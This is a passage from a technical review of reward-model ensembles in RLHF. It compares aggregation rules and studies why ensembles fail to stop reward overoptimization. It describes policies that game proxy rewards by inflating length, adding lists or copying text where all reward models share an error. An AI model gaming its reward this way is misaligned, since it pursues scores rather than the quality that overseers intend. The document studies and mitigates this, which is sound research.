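- Mean minus a spread penalty: r̄ − γV, where V is the average of (rᵢ − r̄)² and γ sets the strength of the penalty

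*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) calls the last rule uncertainty-weighted optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues use a version that subtracts the standard deviation, √V, instead of the variance. Each ensemble member can add its own offset to all its scores for a prompt, so the members' scores need a common zero point before their median or minimum is meaningful.

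Suppose the five members of an ensemble score three responses to the same prompt. Response A is sound, the first member greatly overrates response B, and the last member underrates response C, which the others score highly.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − √V | Mean − 0.5V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
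| B | 9.0, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 0.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The mean ranks B above A because one large error can outweigh four sensible scores. The other rules all rank A above B, but the minimum and both spread penalties also rank A above C, although four of the five members score C higher. Conservative rules therefore protect against overrated responses but also reject some good ones.

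The two spread penalties also depend differently on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a γ that suits the variance penalty for one ensemble may be too strong for another with larger scores.

### A simulated test

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a simulated setting like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to about 46,000 instructions. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained five reward models on the same data, usually with 44 million parameters each. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the data, so these were finetune ensembles.

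Best-of-n selected from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which is about 8.4 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy. Selecting with an ensemble raised the final gold score over the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization with either kind of label, but taking the mean led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

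In PPO without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

The penalty seems to have helped by limiting how far the policy moved towards responses on which the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of γ = 0.1.

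Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth helped little. The benefits persisted with more training data and with larger reward models, including one about the same size as the policy. Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative optimization "practically eliminates overoptimization" in best-of-n, and does the same in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty.

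The simulation suited ensembles in one respect, because its data included plenty of the noise that ensembles can average out but none of the biases in human judgments that every member would learn. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the data could not contain a bias such as human raters favouring longer answers regardless of quality. The wrong labels were scattered across the data, so they didn't favour any particular kind of response either.

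### Best-of-n with human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the human comparisons for TL;DR and Helpfulness. The members of a pretrain ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those of a finetune ensemble shared one. The researchers scored responses with T5-XXL, the larger reward model, and reported the win rate, which is the share of prompts where the new response scored higher than one from the starting policy.

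On TL;DR with 3-billion-parameter reward models, picking the best of 64 responses with a single model gave a win rate of 85.3%. A finetune ensemble using the mean raised this to 87.3%, and a pretrain ensemble raised it to 90.0%. The finetune ensemble therefore lost about a seventh less often than the single model, and the pretrain ensemble about a third less often. The aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of members, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

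The three-part split of the scores explains most of this difference. Let s be the share of the variance common to all the models, p the share from pretraining and f the share from reward training. Averaging m members leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks only the parts that differ between them. For a model from another pretraining run, the correlation with the score used for selection is then:

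- Single model: s
- Finetune ensemble: s / √(s + p + f/m)
- Pretrain ensemble: s / √(s + (p + f)/m)

In best-of-n, the other model's gain is roughly proportional to this correlation. With the TL;DR values of s = 0.76, p = 0.13 and f = 0.11, five members raise the correlation from 0.76 to 0.80 in a finetune ensemble and to 0.84 in a pretrain ensemble. Adding more members to the finetune ensemble cannot raise it above 0.81, because its members share the same pretraining part. An ensemble of just two reward models from different pretraining runs already reaches 0.81.

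This calculation predicts how much more a pretrain ensemble should help than a finetune ensemble. The prediction uses only the scores that the T5 models gave to each other's selections, so the T5-XXL results provide a separate check. The table shows how much each ensemble's mean rule raised the T5-XXL reward over a single model, at n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness:

| Task and parameters | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | Observed ratio | Predicted ratio |
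|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.024 | 0.114 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.062 | 0.269 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.110 | 0.246 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.035 | 0.091 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.048 | 0.117 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.073 | 0.121 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The predictions are close, considering that some improvements are only a few hundredths of a point. A developer with a few trained reward models could therefore estimate whether a larger ensemble is worthwhile before building it. The calculation only covers agreement with other reward models, though, not errors they all share.

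A single larger reward model is an alternative to an ensemble of small ones. On TL;DR, a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models had a win rate of 85.0%, almost the same as the 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On Helpfulness, the ensemble did slightly better, with 79.2% against 77.9%. The ensemble has 3.85 billion parameters in total, so the two options need broadly similar compute for scoring.

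### Reinforcement learning with human comparisons

In RLHF, the benefit of an ensemble depended heavily on the KL penalty. These are the T5-XXL rewards for policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues, with the ensembles again using the mean:

| Task and reward model size | KL penalty λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.1 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.506 |
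| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.05 | 1.028 | 1.503 | 1.750 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.025 | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.5 | −0.736 | −0.707 | −0.744 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.3 | −0.299 | −0.217 | −0.309 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.787 | 1.073 | 0.964 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.590 | 2.088 | 1.997 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.728 | 2.356 | 2.366 |

The largest difference is on Helpfulness at λ = 0.025, where the pretrain ensemble finished almost 1.6 points above the single model and 1.2 points above the finetune ensemble. But a developer who could measure the outcome would not choose that penalty for any of the three. With the best tested penalty for each, the single model reached 1.43, the finetune ensemble 1.50 and the pretrain ensemble 1.75. The pretrain ensemble's main advantage here is that a badly chosen penalty does less damage. Even so, its reward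 fell by half a point when the penalty dropped from 0.05 to 0.025, so it too overoptimized.

On TL;DR, pretrain ensembles did not clearly outperform finetune ensembles. At λ = 0.01, the two scored almost the same, and both beat the single model by more than 0.6 points. At the other four penalties, the finetune ensemble was slightly ahead. The near-tie at λ = 0.01 depends on the aggregation rule. With the median, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.431 and the finetune ensemble 2.206.

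Comparing the ensembles at the same λ is somewhat unfair to the pretrain ensemble, because averaging more varied members reduces the variance of the score. If scores are jointly normal, the exact RLHF solution moves the policy by

KL = (variance of the driving score) / (2λ²)

while an outside model's gain equals its covariance with the driving score, divided by λ. That covariance is the common part s for a single model and for both ensembles. At a given λ, all three should therefore produce the same gain by the outside measure, but the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR finetune ensemble should need about 9% less KL than a single model, and the pretrain ensemble about 19% less. The rewards at the two strongest TL;DR penalties are indeed within 0.1 points of each other. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, the pretrain ensembles consistently did better than the finetune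 ensembles.

Ensembles also did better when PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data used for T5-XXL and the reward models, evaluated the 3-billion-parameter models. In best-of-n, ensembles significantly outperformed single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than other ensembles on TL;DR, but the types of ensemble did not differ significantly on Helpfulness. In RLHF, pretrain ensembles achieved equal or better win rates at lower KL divergence, most clearly on Helpfulness.

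Eisenstein and colleagues were therefore more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. This is their main disagreement, since both groups agree that ensembles usually beat a single reward model. The human data are more relevant here because they can contain biases that the simulation excluded. However, the groups also used different models, tasks and training lengths, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

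### Cheaper ensembles

A pretrain ensemble repeats pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage of development, for each member. Even a finetune ensemble multiplies the storage and compute needed for the reward model. Several methods reduce these requirements, but generally by making the members share more of their weights, which limits how much they can differ.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an ensemble of reward models by giving each member its own LoRA correction to one frozen language model. Each correction often has less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. It is the product of two small matrices, B and A. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so every member's correction starts at zero. The researchers found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty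 poorly, probably because the members stayed too similar.

To make the members differ, they stacked the A matrices and added a training term that increases the ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. The term encourages the corrections to respond to different directions in the network's internal representation. The members still share the same pretraining, since they all use the same frozen model.

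The comparisons also constrain these members less than they would constrain separately trained models. The training objective applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average of the members' scores, so one member can rank a pair incorrectly as long as the others compensate. Some of the spread in their scores may therefore come from the diversity term rather than from uncertainty about what raters prefer.

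During policy training, Zhai and colleagues subtract an uncertainty penalty, a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores, from the mean score. They also keep a separate KL penalty, which they argue is weak on its own against some bad responses. For a single sampled response, the KL penalty is proportional to log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which is negative if the policy is less likely to write the response than the starting policy was. If the reward model overrates such a response, the KL penalty does nothing to discourage it, but the uncertainty penalty can. In tests on TL;DR and Helpfulness, they reported that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization, as measured by larger or more extensively trained gold reward models.

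LoRA ensembles still need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to use uncertainty estimates that don't require an ensemble.

Weight averaging avoids having to run several models. In WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers train several reward models under different conditions and average their weights into one network. If the models differed only in a linear head, this would give exactly the mean of their scores, because the average of w₁ · h and w₂ · h equals the average of w₁ and w₂ applied to h. In deeper networks the match is only approximate. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has covered only finetune ensembles. Separately pretrained networks can represent the same feature in different places, so averaging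 their weights directly would generally not produce a working model. The merged network also gives only one score, so a developer can't take a median or a minimum, or penalize disagreement.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of a single network instead. They copy each feed-forward layer of a language model into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the network chooses among the other seven for each token. After training on preference data, they merge the eight into one layer:

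merged weights = 0.75 × (shared expert) + 0.25 × (weighted average of the other seven)

All eight experts start as identical copies, so they differ only in what they learn during reward training. The seven specialized experts contribute an average of less than 4% each to the merged weights. Any diversity from this method is therefore limited, although training with several experts may help in other ways.

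With TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model scored a batch of responses in 382 milliseconds, about the same as an ordinary reward model, whereas an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble. In PPO, the versions trained with four or six active experts generally achieved higher gold scores than the ensembles and WARM, but these scores still fell after peaking.

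When GPT-4.1 nano compared the finished policies, the results were less one-sided. The version with six active experts won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The version with four won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The baselines were also weak, so these results provide little evidence about how the method would compare with an ensemble of well-trained reward models. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model was only 44.6% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the mean ensemble was 55.0% accurate.

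### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee and colleagues built an ensemble of ten reward models that share all their weights except those in their linear heads. They partly trained one reward model based on Gemma 2B, attached nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads, which have 20,480 weights in total. The ensemble takes about 9 gigabytes of storage, compared with roughly 90 for ten full models. Training the heads took 7 hours, compared with 51 for the initial model.

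All ten heads use the same internal representation, so the linear analysis applies directly. If the comparisons constrain every direction of that representation, the heads disagree only because their training stopped before they converged. They trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which with this kind of optimizer would typically move each weight by no more than about 0.02. Initial weights in a layer of this size are commonly about that large, so much of the disagreement may come from the random starting values. The spread may still be useful, since it is likely to be greatest in directions that the comparisons barely constrain, but it can't reveal errors in the shared representation.

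Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement to adjust the KL penalty for each response. Their policies maximize the average of

r̄(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r̄ is the mean of the ten scores and σ² is their variance. A response on which the heads disagree can therefore rise only a little above its starting probability, while one on which they agree can rise much further. For a simplified version of this method, the researchers prove that weighting by variance never increases the chance of ending up with a worse policy than the starting one. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, which rules out errors shared across responses.

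They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the weighted penalty and compared them with the 80 trained by standard PPO. With the penalty, 5% of policies scored worse than the starting policy on the Llama-based reward model used as the true reward, compared with 29% under standard PPO. The average reward was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from directing the penalty at uncertain responses. The KL term has a weight of 1 in the standard version, while the heads' variance averaged more than 4 on benchmark responses. The weighted version therefore probably applied a much stronger penalty overall, which could itself have made the policies more consistent. Testing a uniform penalty with the same average strength would separate the two effects.

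Raw variance can also include harmless prompt offsets, where a head scores every response to a prompt higher or lower by the same amount. Suppose two heads give response A scores of 1 and −1, and response B scores of −1 and 1, so the variance is 1 for both responses. If the first head's scores for that prompt all rise by 3 and the second's all fall by 3, A's scores become 4 and −4, and B's become 2 and −2. The variances are now 16 and 4, so A's penalty is four times B's, although the mean scores and each head's preference are unchanged.

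Banerjee and colleagues tested whether offsets explained all the disagreement between heads. They measured the variance across heads of the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses, where any offset cancels. This variance was also substantial, so the heads did disagree about the responses themselves. The paper's penalty still used the raw variance, which includes the offsets. A developer could avoid this problem by first subtracting each head's average score over several responses to the same prompt.

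## Why do ensembles miss errors that all members share?

An ensemble lowers the score of a bad response only if enough of its members score that response poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for cases where too few did. They inspected the outputs of policies trained by RLHF and found five ways these outputs differed sharply from both the starting policy's outputs and the training data. They then tracked each difference while training policies against the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter reward models, and against its members individually.

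| Task | Change during RLHF | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Lists appeared in about 50% of answers | Lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| TL;DR | Summaries became about twice as long | Preferred summaries slightly longer than rejected ones |
| TL;DR | The longest character sequence shared with the post doubled | A slight preference for copying |
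| XSum/NLI | Summaries became shorter | Labels covered only factual consistency |
| XSum/NLI | Numbers became rarer | Labels covered only factual consistency |

The ensemble prevented none of these changes, but the reasons differ between tasks.

Eisenstein and colleagues report that the share of outputs with lists rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, so the members may not have agreed completely. The mean can reward lists even when some members don't. If three members add a point for a list and two add nothing, the mean adds 0.6 points and the median adds a full point.

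The equal rates of 8% show that raters did not favour lists overall. If lists had occurred independently in the two answers, about 15% of pairs would have compared an answer with a list to one without. Raters would have preferred the answer with the list in about half of these pairs, which is evidence against a bonus for lists. But some requests, such as those for book titles, tend to produce two lists or none, and these pairs reveal little about whether raters like lists. In either case, the ratings do not explain why a reward model would favour lists. The preference may have come from how the networks represent text, for example if they represent lists similarly to the thorough answers that raters did prefer.

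Length and copying are different because the data favoured both slightly, and optimization can turn a slight preference into a large change. Suppose that when two summaries differ in length by one standard deviation, raters choose the longer one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.1 points per standard deviation. If lengths are normally distributed under the starting policy, the exact RLHF solution raises the average length by 0.1/λ standard deviations. That is 0.2 at λ = 0.5 but 10 at λ = 0.01, the penalty used for the TL;DR results in the table. Real summaries couldn't grow that much, since the policy could write at most 128 tokens. New seeds don't remove the preference, because it is in the data. The data don't determine how far the preference should extend beyond the range of the comparisons, but the networks all kept rewarding length well past it.

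On XSum/NLI, a short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could contradict the article. High scores for such summaries may be correct for factual consistency, but the labels did not cover how informative a summary was. Ensembles brought only small improvements on this task, and pretrain ensembles did little better than finetune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is because short responses were a simple way to score well with every model.

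These measurements show how far the policies moved from the data, but not how people would rate the results. Longer summaries can be better, although Eisenstein and colleagues considered these too verbose. T5-XXL gave the ensemble-trained policy whose summaries doubled in length a score of 2.04, higher than any policy trained against the same ensemble with a stronger KL penalty. But T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it may overrate length too, and some of the ensembles' measured advantage in RLHF could be shared error.

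### Unanimous and wrong

In the earlier example of three candidate answers, reward models with formatting weights of −1, 0 and 1 fitted the comparisons equally well, but each scored a different answer highest. Averaging their scores would have ranked A, the fully correct answer, first with 2 points, ahead of C with 1.6 and B with 1.

Now suppose that the pretrained model already associates heavy formatting with quality, so that three training runs return weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These models fit the comparisons just as well as the original three. With the same score, 2c + w·f, they rate the candidates as follows:

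| Candidate | c | f | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | **2.5** | **4** | **5.5** | **4** | **2.5** |
| C | 0.8 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

B is only half right, but all three models give it the highest score, and it also has the highest mean, median and minimum. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers B's mean score to about 2.8, which is still above A's. A would win only if the penalty were more than about 1.6 standard deviations.

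The comparisons are compatible with any weight, but these training runs produce only weights near 1. Adding more seeds would estimate the procedure's average weight more precisely, but would not move that average towards zero. The spread of an ensemble therefore measures how much the results of training vary, which can be much less than the data allow.

The members in this example disagree more about B than about A, but ensembles of deep networks may not show even that warning sign. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the options are closely matched, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move a policy into regions where every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that other methods that ignore distance from the training data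 may have the same problem, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network.

### How much error averaging leaves

Suppose an ensemble has m members whose errors each have variance s², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each averaging ρs². Dividing by m² gives the error variance of the mean:

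s² · (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m)

With five members and a correlation of 0.6, this is s² · (0.2 + 0.48) = 0.68s². Independent errors would have left only 0.2s². The effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models that would do equally well, is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which comes to about 1.5 here. As m grows, the error variance approaches ρs², so even an unlimited number of members would leave 0.6s² and be worth only 1.7 independent models.

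The remaining 0.32s² appears as disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, show that the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean is

s² · (1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m

provided that the members have the same prompt offset. This quantity and the error variance of the mean always add up to s². If ρ rises while s² stays the same, the members agree more and their mean becomes less reliable. A penalty on disagreement therefore responds only to the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

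Two accurate reward models have highly correlated scores because both track quality, even if their errors are unrelated. Estimating the error correlation ρ therefore requires some knowledge of true quality, not just the models' scores.

### What selection does with the remaining error

For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on overstatement, the amount by which the selected response's score exceeds its true quality. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the errors of the ensemble's mean score on n responses, and suppose that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The average of e^(tz) is then at most e^(t²v/2) for any positive t. Since e^(t · largest z) can't exceed the sum of all n terms, it follows that

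average of the largest z ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log n / v), which gives

average overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

The average loss of quality, compared with choosing the best of the n responses, is at most twice this. At n = 64, the limits on overstatement are:

| Score used for selection | v | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model | s² | 2.88s |
| Mean of five, correlation 0.6 | 0.68s² | 2.38s |
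| Mean of unlimited members, correlation 0.6 | 0.6s² | 2.23s |
| Mean of five, independent errors | 0.2s² | 1.29s |

Five correlated members lower the limit on overstatement by about 18%, whereas five independent ones would lower it by 55%. Actual overstatement is usually below this limit because the response with the largest error isn't always the one selected. If quality is also normally distributed with variance s², the expected overstatement at n = 64 is about 1.66s for one model and 1.23s for the five correlated members. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, and found that average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

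The limit depends on the assumption about tails, which can fail even when the variance is known. A rare kind of response that every member greatly overrates would add little to the variance measured on ordinary responses, yet best-of-n would select it whenever it appeared. The result also extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still satisfy the assumption after adaptation. Afrin and Shihab warn that RLHF can violate this condition because the policy keeps changing during training.

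### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Suppose three reward models give a response 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 points. They would give the same scores whether its true quality was 3, with errors of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, or 1, with errors of 2.1, 2 and 1.9.

Afrin and Shihab generalize this argument. Leaving out prompt offsets, member j's score is

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + eⱼ(x, y)

where q is true quality and eⱼ is the member's error. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, add it to q, and subtract it from every eⱼ. Each score becomes (q + h) + (eⱼ − h), which equals the original score. The differences between members don't change either, but the error of their mean changes by −h. Nothing calculated from the scores can therefore distinguish the two cases, however many members or responses there are. Finding the shared error takes outside evidence about quality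 or an assumption about how the errors arise.

The T5 summarization models show how much this matters. For the 3-billion-parameter models, about 76% of the variance in scores was common to models from different pretraining runs. That share could be mostly quality or include a large shared error. If quality is uncorrelated with the errors, both of these divisions fit:

| | Mostly quality | Large shared error |
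|---|---|---|
| Variance from true quality | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Variance from shared error | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Variance from each model's own error | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error variance in the mean of five | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The models' scores would have the same correlation and spread in both cases, but the ensemble's error variance would be almost four times larger in the second.

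If researchers estimate each member's error by subtracting a reference model's score from the member's score, the reference's own error enters every estimate. Afrin and Shihab prove that when this error is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to every variance and covariance of the estimated errors. The members then appear to share an error that belongs to the reference. Two references with independent errors would avoid this, but such pairs are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references, and the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

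### A small audit

A program can check the answers to maths problems, so no reference model is needed. Afrin and Shihab used 320 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and sampled 32 answers to each from SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. They scored the answers with five judges and tested all 31 combinations of those judges. They used 200 problems to calibrate the methods and the other 120 for the final test.

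Using the mean score of all five judges to select from 32 answers reduced overstatement by 0.107 points compared with the average single judge (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The share of selected answers that were correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Reducing overstatement doesn't guarantee a much better choice, because averaging can lower a wrong answer's score and still leave it ranked first.

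No other aggregation rule was clearly better than the mean, which selected a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement, and weighting by the covariance of the errors each selected 13. CARE, a method designed to model causes of shared error, selected 11, and the best single judge selected 9. A correct answer was available for 44 of the problems, so even the best rules missed most of them.

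The audit is too small to rule out useful differences between the rules, since 12 correct selections and 13 differ by only one problem. It covers only one task and one weak generator, which solved 3% of items. It tests best-of-n without training a policy. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the selection error from 80 of the problems, but the result was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

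In a separate test, they estimated that four public reward models (two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral) were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. But they measured errors against a Llama-based reward model, whose own errors may have made the four look more alike than they were.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between ensemble members can be a poor guide to which scores are wrong, even when the members share no large error. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this before the T5 experiments, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built ensembles from a single pretrained language model and gave each member a new random final layer. Each member also received a different random half of the comparisons in the first pass, which it then reused. They labeled the comparisons with another reward model, trained on the full set of human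 summary comparisons, so that they would know the correct preference probabilities.

The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and rose only to 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's combined probabilities matched how often it was right, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

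Disagreement was also little help in choosing which comparisons raters should label. Gleave and Irving used a 417-million-parameter ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons from a large pool. Selecting those on which the members disagreed most did not significantly improve accuracy over selecting at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. The T5 pretrain ensembles were more diverse, which supports that explanation. However, Gleave and Irving tested only summarization, and their measure would not count a mistake that the ensemble shared with the model supplying the labels. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and reports that model size and initialization affect performance most, which also suggests that the starting model matters.

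### Different model families

Studies of language models suggest that using models from different companies, instead of only changing the seed, does less to make errors independent than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

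Some agreement beyond chance is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. On the first leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate ones may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

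A model's errors can also distort its judgment of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the effective-number formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, using items that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. On a set of preference comparisons from the original RewardBench, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote there was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for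 the best single judge.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would have been. They gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors may not be clear mistakes, because the "correct" label was whichever one most people chose, and people often disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges was only 2.7.

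Mixing model families made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

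These were general-purpose language models making judgments from instructions, so the figures may not carry over to reward models. Members of a reward model ensemble are usually all trained on the same preference comparisons, which was not true of these models. That shared dataset would be an additional source of shared error even in an ensemble built on several companies' base models, because every member could learn any preference for length or copying in the raters' choices.

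## What other evidence or constraints can settle what comparisons leave open?

Developers need information from outside the comparisons that the reward models share to correct an error that every model makes. They can get it, for example, by collecting new comparisons or by checking answers with a program. They can also leave parts of the reward undetermined and limit how strongly the policy depends on those parts, which can reduce the damage without correcting the error.

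The ensemble whose three reward models agreed on the wrong answer is a useful test case. All three gave formatting too much weight, so the half-right answer B beat the correct answer A under every aggregation rule. B's mean score was 4 and A's was 2.

### New comparisons on the policy's outputs

In iterated RLHF, developers optimize a policy, collect comparisons of its outputs, train a new reward model and optimize again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds in a simulated setting. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

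In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. Training on the comparisons from all the rounds together worked best, but the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

More data probably explains part of the improvement, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. But a reward model trained only on the fourth round's comparisons also did much better than the first round's, with the same number of instructions, so the source of the comparisons also mattered. This version had only four random seeds, however, compared with eight for the others.

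In these results, the policy restarted from the original weights in each round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, it could not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied.

A lack of variety also makes the new comparisons less informative. Both responses in a pair came from the latest policy, so if that policy formats everything heavily, raters never compare a heavily formatted answer with a plain one, and the weight on formatting stays undetermined. Pairing the new policy's responses with the original policy's would avoid this problem.

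New comparisons can correct an error shared by every reward model if raters recognize it, but not a bias in the raters themselves. This simulation, like that of Coste and colleagues, did not include such a bias.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method in which the reward model learns from the policy's outputs by self-supervision while the policy trains, without new labels. This may help the reward model adapt to new kinds of response, but it adds no outside evidence about quality. By Afrin and Shihab's argument, it therefore can't reveal a shared error.

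### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer who suspects a problem with formatting can ask raters to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in formatting. In the linear model, 400 such comparisons would give w a standard error of 0.1 if f differed by one in each pair and raters were about evenly split. The 10,000 ordinary comparisons in the earlier example, where the feature typically differed by 0.1, gave a standard error of 0.2. B overtakes A only when w is above 1/3, so the 400 matched pairs would usually be enough to detect the error.

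In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used matched pairs to test reward models for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's comparisons, disagreed with the majority of the judges 39.4% of the time on average.

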